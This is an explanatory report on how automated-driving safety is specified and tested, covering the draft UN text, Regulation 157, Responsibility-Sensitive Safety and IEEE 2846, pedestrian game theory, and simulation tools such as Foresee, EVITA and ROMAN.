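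In the United States, federal safety standards must be objective so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether a vehicle complies. According to Sidley, no federal regulation dealt specifically with the safety of automated driving systems as of March 2026. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing vehicle standards apply to new designs, particularly those with automated driving. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA sought opinions on the draft UN text and its bearing on future US rules. The agency is also planning a separate rule on assessing automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand the agency's authority over these systems.

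Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations. For now, federal regulators mostly decide after an incident whether a car should have coped, using their power over safety defects, which rests on the idea of "unreasonable risk". In the Santa Monica case, for example, the question is whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school. Manufacturers have no federal figure to design to beforehand, and there is no guarantee to pedestrians that anyone outside the company has checked the car.

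### Fixed numbers or a careful driver?

A numerical requirement is easy to test. Two laboratories can send a dummy across a track at 5 km/h and expect the same result, and the manufacturer knows when its vehicle has met the requirement. Publishing the number also lets people criticise the assumption behind it. Anyone can read Regulation 157 and ask why its test pedestrian never runs, but companies usually keep the equivalent figures in their software secret.

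A numerical limit has the disadvantage of not covering how a vehicle behaves beyond it. Suppose the rule requires a vehicle to stop for a pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, and two systems both do. When the pedestrian crosses at 8 km/h, one system brakes hard and hits them at 10 km/h, while the other doesn't brake at all. Both systems meet the requirement, although the second is far more dangerous.

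A general standard covers the runner, the hidden child and situations that nobody has listed, because a careful driver would try to cope with all of them. But someone still has to decide what that driver would do, including how fast they would approach. Waymo's comparison for Santa Monica left out the choice of approach speed.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argues that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objects that the draft does not define the human baseline. But the two groups disagree about who should check the result. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance wants to keep self-certification and doubts that outside testers could assess the full range of real situations.

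It is better to combine numerical limits with a general duty, as Regulation 157 partly does. The limits should be a minimum, and the duty should continue beyond them. To make that duty enforceable, an authority could test on both sides of each limit. For example, it could test with a pedestrian moving at 5, 8 and 11 km/h and require the impact speed to rise gradually rather than jump. It could also publish its definition of the reference driver, including how fast that driver approaches a blocked view, so that manufacturers cannot choose a convenient one.

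Countries can add such detail themselves. In January, China's representative told a UN working group that the country's national regulation would build on the draft UN text with more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's record of the meeting.

Someone still has to choose the numbers, and stricter ones make cars slow down more often. A car doing 60 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 1.34 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 1.9 metres and one running at 10 km/h covers 3.7. A car that had to allow for anyone nearby running into its path would therefore have to slow down for people almost twice as far away as a car that allowed only for walking. On many streets, that means nearly everyone on the pavement. How much delay to accept to protect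 the few who do run out is a public decision that manufacturers should not make privately.

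## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846: assumptions about others as numbers

Regulation 157 sets numbers for a few kinds of behaviour, such as how fast a pedestrian crosses a motorway. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model that does the same for almost every situation in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while working at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

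"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, offers an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving. To show that an automated driving system is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and start again after every change to the planning software.

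RSS starts instead from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers cannot plan for the worst possible behaviour from everyone nearby, so they make assumptions about how badly others are likely to behave. RSS turns these assumptions into limits on speed, acceleration, braking and response time.

### Five rules and a guarantee

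The model formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the back of the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of someone.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where the view is blocked.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

Under the third rule, a green light does not entitle a car to drive into someone already in the junction. Under the fifth, a car must avoid a crash if it can, whoever is at fault. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of veering across a lane line when an object suddenly appears ahead.

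The car calculates a safe distance along the road and a safe distance sideways for each road user nearby. A situation is dangerous when the actual distances in both directions are shorter than the safe ones. Each party must then make a "proper response". When one car follows another, for example, the rear car may carry on for a short response time, and must then brake at a stated minimum rate until the distance is safe again. The car works out its response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. The definitions never require it to speed up for one road user while braking for another, so the limits do not conflict.

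The proof is by induction. The cars start at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper responses prevent a collision until the distance is safe again or the cars have stopped. Therefore, if every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions.

If a car follows the rules but other road users do not, RSS gives a much weaker guarantee, that the car will not be responsible for a collision. Other drivers can still hit it, and it can still hit someone who moves faster or brakes harder than the model assumes. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that such a car "will never cause an accident", but in RSS, causing an accident means failing to make a proper response. RSS therefore has the conditional form described at the start, and it does not promise safety to a pedestrian who breaks its assumptions.

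### The safe following distance

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r: the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the gap;
- v_f: the speed of the front car;
- ρ: the rear car's response time;
- a_acc: the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
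- b_min: the braking that the rear car will at least achieve;
- b_max: the hardest braking that it assumes from the front car.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car's acceleration is 2 m/s² and its braking is 5 m/s², and it assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The gap is

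10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car would have needed a gap of 34.35 metres. The gap is 5 metres too short, so the rear car hits the stationary car at about 16 mph. This is the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the first half-second. If the rear car holds its speed instead, the gap is 0.65 metres too short and the cars collide at about 6 mph.

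Other changes to the assumptions matter more:

| Change to the example | Safe gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.35 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 34.35 |
| Rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 40.4 |
| Response time is 1 second | 44.4 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 54.35 |

The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake, so the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes a maximum braking rate. They accept that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than this, and that setting the maximum very high makes driving extremely defensive. They want regulators to choose the maximum.

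### Red lights, pedestrians and blocked views

In RSS, a route with a green light has priority over one with a red light. A car with priority can drive normally as long as the other driver could still stop before the junction. If that driver does not brake, the fifth rule requires the car with priority to avoid the crash if it can. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) likewise wants automated vehicles to detect red-light violations and brake in time.

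The fifth rule can take effect late. Suppose two cars approach a junction at 15 m/s (34 mph), and the driver with the red light doesn't slow down. With the values above, that driver has to start braking by about 33 metres from the junction to stop before it. The model then allows half a second to respond, so failing to brake becomes a breach at about 26 metres. If the car with the green light is equally far away and also takes half a second to respond, it has 18 metres left for braking. It has to brake at about 6 m/s² to stop, which is possible on a dry road but perhaps not on a wet one. RSS allows the car to slow down earlier but does not require it.

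Whether pedestrians have priority depends on the street. On a typical residential street they do, and a car must allow for a standing person moving off in any direction. Assuming the person responds within 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the car must be able to stop at least 0.5 metres from them. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but their formula and values produce about 5.

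On faster roads with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that nobody will run from the pavement into the road. But a car must let someone cross if they enter the road far enough ahead for it to stop. This rule would have covered Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, who was already walking across the lanes when Uber's car still had room to stop, but only if the software had tracked her correctly.

Where something blocks its view, a car must assume that a road user could be in any hidden position, moving at any speed up to a stated limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat faster movement as unreasonable, and they let a car assume that a child behind a parked vehicle will not run out just in front of it. If the limit for hidden pedestrians is low, a car could pass a queue of vehicles outside a school at 17 mph, as a Waymo car did in Santa Monica, and still follow these rules. A higher limit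 would require it to slow down.

They similarly allow a car following another on a motorway to assume that no stationary vehicle is hidden just beyond the car ahead, because the driver ahead would already be braking if they had kept a safe distance. At 30 m/s (67 mph), allowing for a hidden stationary vehicle would require a gap of at least 45 metres, even with braking at 10 m/s² and no response time. If the driver ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit it without having broken a rule. The authors accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for such a crash.

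### What IEEE 2846 requires

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on these assumptions. It lists the kinds of behaviour for which a model must assume a limit, but does not prescribe RSS or any other model. An assumption must cover what is reasonably foreseeable, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

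IEEE (2022) presented the near-final draft three months before publication. It included these examples:

| Situation | Limits to assume for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving with someone behind | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
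| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses ahead | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Someone approaches from the opposite direction | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, widest drift within the lane |
| Junction with a clear view | Hardest and weakest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Junction with a blocked view | Hardest braking, highest acceleration forwards and sideways, fastest change of direction |

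The limits apply to pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles, except in the crossing situation, where they don't apply to vehicles. The draft explicitly included rule-breakers, namely pedestrians who cross against a signal and drivers who go through a junction against one. A designer who follows the standard therefore cannot assume that everyone obeys traffic signals.

The standard gives no values for these limits, partly because behaviour varies so much between places and situations that no single value would suit a motorway, a school street and a shopping area. IEEE's review of earlier research found top speeds of 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at junctions and, in one group of sources, 12.4 m/s for people running, which is a world-class sprinter's pace. Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid only pedestrians moving at 1.4 m/s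 (5 km/h) or less.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that IEEE 2846 leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers guidance on choosing values, and IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* ties the choice to the type of situation, the road and nearby objects. According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, an amendment that adds situations and types of road user was awaiting publication. The page also states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee overall safety.

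### Who should choose the values?

If manufacturers choose the values, they can make almost any driving comply. Measuring real traffic does not necessarily prevent this. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard's method to nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and took the most extreme value for each kind of behaviour as the limit. In the 328 cases where one vehicle followed another, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was about 2 m/s².

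If the rear car in the earlier example assumed that value, its safe gap at 45 mph would be zero. Nobody in those 328 cases had to make an emergency stop, so the data do not show how hard drivers brake when a child runs into the road. Traffic on a campus with a 50 km/h limit is also a poor guide to faster roads.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) criticises the standard because it sets no procedure for checking conformity, does not specify how the vehicle itself must behave, and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with each other. In the following-distance example, suppose one manufacturer's cars assume that others brake at up to 8 m/s², while another's brake at 10 m/s². A car from the first manufacturer could then run into one from the second, even though both manufacturers have considered the required assumptions.

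Regulators could prevent this by setting common values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose. Germany's rules for automated vehicles, for example, let a designer assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

A common braking limit also has a drawback if cars must obey it themselves. RSS requires a front car not to brake harder than the assumed maximum while the car behind is too close. At 30 mph, a limit of 8 m/s² adds about 2 metres to the braking distance compared with 10 m/s², which could mean hitting a child ahead. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, similarly warn that too strict a braking limit would increase other kinds of collision. It is safer to assume a high maximum, accept longer gaps between cars and let cars brake as hard as they can.

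### Ice, worn brakes and wrong measurements

The formula also requires a car to know its own braking ability, the grip of the road, and the position and speed of the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues, in work funded by Mobileye's parent company Intel, show how uncertain these values are. Brakes fade when hot and work less well after the car drives through a puddle. The front car may have better tyres than its model suggests, or brake on a cleared strip of road while the car behind slides on ice a few centimetres to the side.

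Following distances that allow for the worst combination of braking abilities make normal traffic impossible. Koopman and colleagues calculate the safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph). The gap is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or better (about 5.9 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1 g. It is 727 metres, or 29 seconds of driving, if the rear car may be on ice and the front car may stop almost instantly.

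Their solution is to divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as "flat, dry road" and "possible ice on a hill", each with its own values. The safety proof holds within a region, and the car switches to more cautious values when the evidence changes, such as when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. This makes normal driving possible again, but the proof then depends on the car choosing the right region, which is a matter of probability.

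They also found a mistake in the formula's scope. It compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss an earlier collision if the rear car has better brakes. The original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder. Their correction raises the gap based on the Aachen value from zero to about 1.2 metres, which is still absurdly short at 45 mph because the braking assumption is still wrong.

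*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, checked by theorem-proving software, that cars following RSS in a single lane do not collide. The project also derived monitors that measure whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes. Checking the proof by computer makes a mathematical error much less likely, but it can't establish that the road is dry or that the software has detected the car ahead.

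Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception errors separately, by requiring at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system makes a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 hours, independently of the other, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Testing each system for the 30,000-hour rate takes a realistic amount of data. But heavy rain can impair cameras and lidar together, and the calculation is much too optimistic if their failures coincide.

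*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes the same structure for AI systems in general. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof depends on the world model, just as the RSS proof depends on the assumed braking. RSS is a useful test of the idea because its world model is simple, yet even one number in it, the front car's hardest braking, is difficult to choose.

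### Blameless but dangerous

Under RSS, a car is not always responsible for a collision that slower driving would have prevented. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If she steps out when the car is too close, it is not responsible for hitting her.

Suppose the car is doing 30 mph, with the same values as before. Its safe distance is about 28 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, it actually stops in about 18 metres. What happens to her depends on how far ahead she steps out:

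- **More than 28 metres.** The car must brake and let her cross.
- **Between 18 and 28 metres.** The car would not be responsible for the danger, but the fifth rule requires it to stop because it can.
- **Less than 18 metres.** The car hits her unless it can swerve, and RSS does not hold it responsible.

As in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car doing 20 mph could have stopped for someone 12 metres ahead, but the rules did not require it to slow down.

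A defender of RSS could reply that cars cannot slow to 20 mph for everyone waiting at a crossing, and that regulators can give pedestrians priority on streets where they often step out. Both points are fair, but they mean that the safety of people who break the rules depends on the priorities and limits regulators set, which the proof takes as given.

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the opposite problem, that RSS could assign responsibility to a vehicle whose departure from the proper response turns out to help other people. Whether a car complied with RSS is therefore useful evidence about a crash, but investigators also need to ask whether a different action would have prevented it.

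### Values that change with the situation

Koopman and colleagues apply their regions to children as well as ice. If a car assumed that every parked vehicle hid a child about to run out, traffic would stop. They suggest treating a child as unlikely in the middle of the night, more likely when children are nearby, and very likely when a ball rolls into the road, when the car should slow to a very low speed. A car designed this way would have had good reason to slow down outside the school in Santa Monica at drop-off time.

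More recent work adjusts the values automatically. *SafeCast* (2025) describes software that predicts other road users' movements with different RSS values for highways and cities, and estimates limits such as maximum acceleration and braking from each road user's past movements. The survey *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) lists adapting safety margins to the surroundings as one use of contextual information.

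Estimating limits from past movements lets a car drive less cautiously, but it has the same weakness as the Aachen recordings. A driver who has braked gently for a minute can still brake hard in the next second. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the car tighten its assumptions at any time based on context, but relax them only to a fixed minimum.

Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, object to fixed limits derived from data because these can leave out rare but serious events. They propose a test from negligence law: an event is foreseeable if the burden of preventing it is less than the expected loss, which is the event's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. In their example, a child follows a ball into the road. On a quiet street, they put the burden of stopping at 28,000 and the expected loss at about 1.16 million, so the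 event is foreseeable. It is not foreseeable on a busy highway, where they put the burden at about 1.88 million, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and the expected loss at about 868,000.

The test usefully accounts for how badly someone could be hurt, which a percentile of recorded behaviour leaves out. But its numbers are only illustrative, and it combines the question of whether a driver can foresee the child with the separate question of how to respond. A driver who notices the ball can foresee the child on either road. The higher burden on the highway is a reason to slow down gently instead of stopping abruptly, but the specification should still include the child.

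### People who learn that the car will stop

Other road users also make assumptions about the automated vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes monitoring whether the vehicle behaves as the people around it could reasonably anticipate, a question that IEEE 2846 does not cover. But if a vehicle predictably stops for anyone who steps into the road, more people may do so.

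*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this with game theory. A pedestrian and a driver who both want to go first are playing a version of "chicken", in which each hopes the other will give way. The pedestrian usually waits because she would be hurt in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated vehicle that avoids risk removes much of that uncertainty, so she can cross with little fear.

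Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at once at 1 point and being hit at minus 10,000. If she expects one driver in 1,000 not to brake, her average loss from being hit is 10 points, more than the 1 point she gains by crossing, so she waits. If she expects one robotaxi in 100,000 not to brake, the average loss is only 0.1 points, so with the same preferences she crosses.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a pedestrian who decides whether to cross and a car that then either brakes or keeps going. The pedestrian chooses by working out the car's best response to each option, and the result depends on the car's distance and speed. In the simulations, automated cars slowed down near pedestrians, and it was more common than with human drivers for the pedestrian to cross and the car to keep going. Slowing down early may therefore leave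 enough time for the pedestrian to cross and the car to keep going.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested such a model, Sequential Chicken, with a real automated vehicle and human participants. If vehicles always yield, they argue, pedestrians can learn to claim priority every time, and the vehicles make no progress. The model lets a vehicle credibly threaten not to yield, with either a very small risk of collision or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close. The model fitted the participants' behaviour well, and the results suggest that people were avoiding discomfort as well as collisions. But the experimenters had limited the danger, so participants may have been bolder than they would be in traffic. Soni and Fox call this the first demonstration of the approach with a real vehicle and people, but it does not show whether pedestrians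 exploit robotaxis on city streets.

If people do change their behaviour, limits measured around human drivers will go out of date. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly point out that a simulator that accurately reproduces traffic around one driving policy may be wrong about another, because other drivers may react differently. Engineers would have to keep measuring how often people step out in front of the autonomous vehicles themselves, and revise the assumptions as a fleet grows.

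Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, which Millard-Ball adapted from his study, describes two ways cities could respond. Planners could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could create more streets designed mainly for pedestrians.

A car that threatened a collision would break the fifth rule of RSS if it carried out the threat when it could have stopped. It could make a milder threat by creeping forward at walking pace while staying ready to stop. That might discourage people who step out to save a few seconds, but it would also intimidate people who cross slowly because of age or disability, and the car may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

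## Simulated road users that break the rules

The tests in Regulation 157 use a pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets designers assume a top speed for anyone hidden from view. In a simulator, engineers can see what an ADS does when people behave worse than its specification assumes. They can make pedestrians run, turn back halfway or step out from behind a lorry, thousands of times a night, without hurting anyone. However, engineers learn little about the ADS from a crash in which the simulated pedestrian appears so close to the car that no driver could stop.

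### Ways to create unexpected behaviour

The simplest way to simulate road users who break the rules is to write their misbehaviour by hand. CARLA, a simulator many researchers use, has ready-made scenarios. In one, other vehicles run red lights and the car under test has to avoid them. In another, an obstacle appears just after a turn. Hand-written scenarios are easy to understand and repeat, but they contain only what their writers thought of.

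Engineers can also vary the numbers in a scenario, such as the gap and the closing speed when a driver cuts in. Trying every combination of 20 values for each takes 400 tests, but a scenario with five such numbers would need 3.2 million.

A search avoids running most of these combinations. After each simulation, the search program scores the result, then changes the most promising scenarios slightly and runs them again. Many searches favour scenarios that come close to a collision. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, which starts with a simulated drive in which nothing went wrong. It finds the moments when another road user came close to the car's path and extracts the few seconds around each one. It then swaps the other vehicle for a different model, or changes that vehicle's steering, and runs the clip to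 see whether the near miss becomes a collision.

Researchers can also build a traffic model from recordings of real driving. The model estimates how likely each action is in each situation, and the simulated drivers act with those probabilities. They behave more realistically than scripted drivers, but they make dangerous mistakes as rarely as real drivers do, so most of the simulation time is uneventful.

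### A search from start to finish

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, present a search program called EVITA. It puts several automated cars on the same road, each driven by its own copy of the software under test. For FrenetiX, an open-source program that plans a car's path, the search works as follows:

1. EVITA creates ten random scenarios on a fixed map, each with two to eight cars. It gives every car a starting position, a speed and a destination, and rejects unusable scenarios, such as those where two cars start too close together in the same lane.
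2. It simulates each scenario in steps of 0.1 seconds, for up to 20 seconds.
3. It gives each scenario three scores. One counts how often the cars changed their planned paths because of something nearby. Another measures how much these changes differed from those in earlier scenarios. The last is the number of cars, which EVITA tries to keep low so that engineers can understand what went wrong.
4. It selects the scenarios with the best scores and changes them. It may move a car by up to 50 metres, change its speed or destination, add or remove a car, or combine cars from two scenarios.
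5. It simulates and scores the new scenarios, and repeats the cycle until three hours have passed.

In that time, EVITA runs about 200 to 400 scenarios per map. Its scores don't count collisions, because Cavaleri and colleagues expected varied interactions to produce varied collisions. They compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier program that searches directly for collisions and traffic offences. On Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, and DoppelTest found 30 of four types.

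The search stops at a time limit, so failures may remain undiscovered. Naziri and Stocco measured how much Foresee missed on one driving system. They simulated a ten-second clip around every second of every drive, which took about 66 hours and produced 233 collisions. Foresee ran only the clips it rated riskiest and found 94 collisions in about six hours.

### Who breaks the rules in the test?

Researchers use the word "violation" for different things. Some tests check how the ADS responds when a simulated driver runs a red light, while others check whether the ADS itself runs the light. An ADS that never breaks a traffic law could still hit a pedestrian who crosses against the signal, so a good result in one kind of test is weak evidence of how the ADS would do in the other.

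Naziri and Stocco tested how cars respond to other road users' behaviour. They ran Foresee on InterFuser and Transfuser, two research systems that rank highly on CARLA's public leaderboard. For comparison, they also chose clips at random and with SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images.

In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Apollo itself obeys Chinese traffic law. They trained a neural network, also called ROMAN, to write scenarios in which Apollo would break at least one of 81 formalised clauses of that law, with priority for serious and common offences. They compared ROMAN with two earlier programs, ABLE and LawBreaker.

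In EVITA's tests, the other cars run the same software as the car under test, so they break the rules only when that software does.

| Study | Software tested | Simulations | Found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naziri and Stocco | InterFuser, Transfuser | 34,416 in all, about 1,800 per repetition with Foresee's preferred settings | 122 collisions per repetition | SelfOracle 88, random choice 53 |
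| Cavaleri and colleagues | Apollo | 470 to 570 per search | 53 collisions | DoppelTest 30 |
| Chi and colleagues | Apollo | 512 or 1,024 per road layout | 6.4 to 9.9 violations per scenario, depending on the layout | ABLE 5.9 to 9.1, LawBreaker 3.4 to 6.8 |

In the scenario where other vehicles run red lights, InterFuser had about 22 collisions in 167 clips, and Transfuser had two in 71. Both systems had completed the original drives without a collision.

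Naziri and Stocco also ran Foresee on Apollo, which had 30 failures in 144 clips. Of these, 21 were collisions with fixed objects such as walls and poles. When another vehicle drifted into its lane, Apollo tended to swerve sharply, wobble from side to side and leave the lane. The other driver created the danger, but Apollo's reaction led to the crash. Apollo did not have these crashes in normal traffic, so a test with only well-behaved drivers would have missed the problem.

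ROMAN's totals are harder to interpret because of how the traffic laws were translated into formulas. One clause allows a car to turn right at a red light if it does not obstruct anyone. The formula, which comes from the LawBreaker project, instead requires the car to exceed a certain speed within a set distance if the way is clear. A car that waited would be counted as breaking the law, even though waiting is legal. Several of the clauses that Apollo broke only in ROMAN's tests also concern when a car may move, including one that lets a car already past the stop line continue on yellow. Some of the violations in the table may therefore be cases where the car was harmlessly cautious.

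Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar legal check on board a real vehicle in field tests. Their software uses a language model to work out which traffic provisions apply in a situation and what they require of the car. In a test of matching 310 legal provisions to types of traffic situation, it found 95% of the correct matches, but about a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. A monitor with that error rate could report violations of laws that don't apply. Like ROMAN, it checks the car's own conduct and does not test how the car copes with rule-breakers.

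### The University of Michigan's two tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan want an independent body to test automated vehicles before companies deploy them widely. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes two tests they can run without knowing how the vehicle's software works.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test. Each skill has its own scenario, such as a driver cutting in or someone crossing away from a crosswalk. To demonstrate a skill, the vehicle has to avoid a collision in every case the testers select. The cases range from easy to difficult because Liu and colleagues do not want to test only extreme events. They cite research in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

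The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. The simulated drivers behave like recorded ones, except that each has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. These lapses lead to unscripted red-light running, dangerous cut-ins and conflicts at roundabouts. The researchers then adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics.

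Such mistakes are too rare to wait for, so the simulator makes them more common and corrects for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. At each dangerous moment, it picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and makes a risky move by that vehicle more likely. Each simulated drive then counts with the weight

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the simulation.

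Suppose a nearby driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters, and the vehicle under test crashes in half of these cases. Testers would have to simulate about a million ordinary encounters to observe 50 crashes. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in 1 of every 10 encounters, they need only about 1,000 encounters. The cut-in is then 1,000 times more common than in reality, so each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 crash per 20,000 encounters, which matches the real rate.

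Liu, Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The system had only six of the 14 skills. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The tests also uncovered dangerous situations that the researchers had not known about.

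They also used a real vehicle at Mcity, the university's test track. According to an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the vehicle drove several laps among simulated traffic and had various virtual crashes, consistent with those in the full simulation. One is especially relevant to rule-breaking road users, because the other driver was supposed to yield but the automated vehicle could have avoided the collision by acting earlier.

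The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on the traffic model. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the test will count about half as many crashes from that cause as it should. Importance sampling cannot correct for behaviour that the model never produces. The errors added to the simulation are those of drivers who overlook someone, so the test may leave out a driver who deliberately races through a red light, or a pedestrian who steps out because they expect robotaxis always to stop.

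The simulator also estimates which moves are dangerous using a model of human driving in place of the ADS. It may therefore do little extra testing in situations where the ADS fails but a human would cope easily.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A search that rewards collisions favours the easiest ones to create, such as a pedestrian stepping out one metre ahead of the car. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call the result a false rejection, meaning that the vehicle fails a test it could not physically have passed. They argue that most methods for generating critical situations produce false rejections because they ignore how hard the vehicle can brake or accelerate.

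Foresee may have this problem too. Naziri and Stocco describe its steering changes as slight, but the program picks a random angle from the whole range the simulator accepts. Its checks ensure that the vehicles fit into the available gaps and obey the simulator's physics, but not that the car under test could have avoided the collision.

Researchers can filter out unavoidable crashes in several ways, but each filter can also hide a specification gap.

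One option is to put a reference driver model in the same situation and keep only the crashes that it avoids. Waymo uses such a model to set the pass mark in its collision avoidance tests. But an ADS may react faster than the model, and this filter would discard crashes that only the ADS could have avoided. The model also usually starts at the speed the ADS had chosen, so the filter would have discarded the Santa Monica crash without testing whether the car approached too fast.

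Another filter keeps a crash only if some manoeuvre could have prevented it. Liu and colleagues apply this to cut-ins by calculating the braking required. If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the vehicle behind has to brake at 10² / (2 × 10) = 5 m/s², before allowing for its reaction time. At 5 metres it would need 10 m/s², which is more than many roads allow, so they leave such cases out of the competency test.

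However, whether the car could have avoided a crash depends on when the calculation starts. A filter that calculates from the moment a person steps out discards crashes that the car could have avoided by approaching more slowly. It also removes the tests that show whether a car brakes to soften an impact, so it would have hidden Uber's rule against braking fully for that purpose.

Researchers can also discard behaviour that is too unlikely in real traffic. This removes absurd scenarios, such as ten pedestrians jumping into the road together, but it can also remove rare behaviour that matters. The ten-year crash history of the road where Elaine Herzberg died contained no pedestrian injuries, so a filter based on those records could have removed her crossing.

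The riskiest filter for this purpose is fault, which removes crashes that another road user caused by breaking the law. Li and colleagues come close to this by limiting their work to "nominal" conditions, in which all other road users obey traffic regulations. They give aggressive rule-breaking as an example of how testers create unmanageable situations. This limit is reasonable for comparing driving systems under equal conditions, but a vehicle could pass every remaining test without trying to avoid someone who runs a red light. A fault filter might also have discarded the crash at Mcity in which the vehicle had the right of way.

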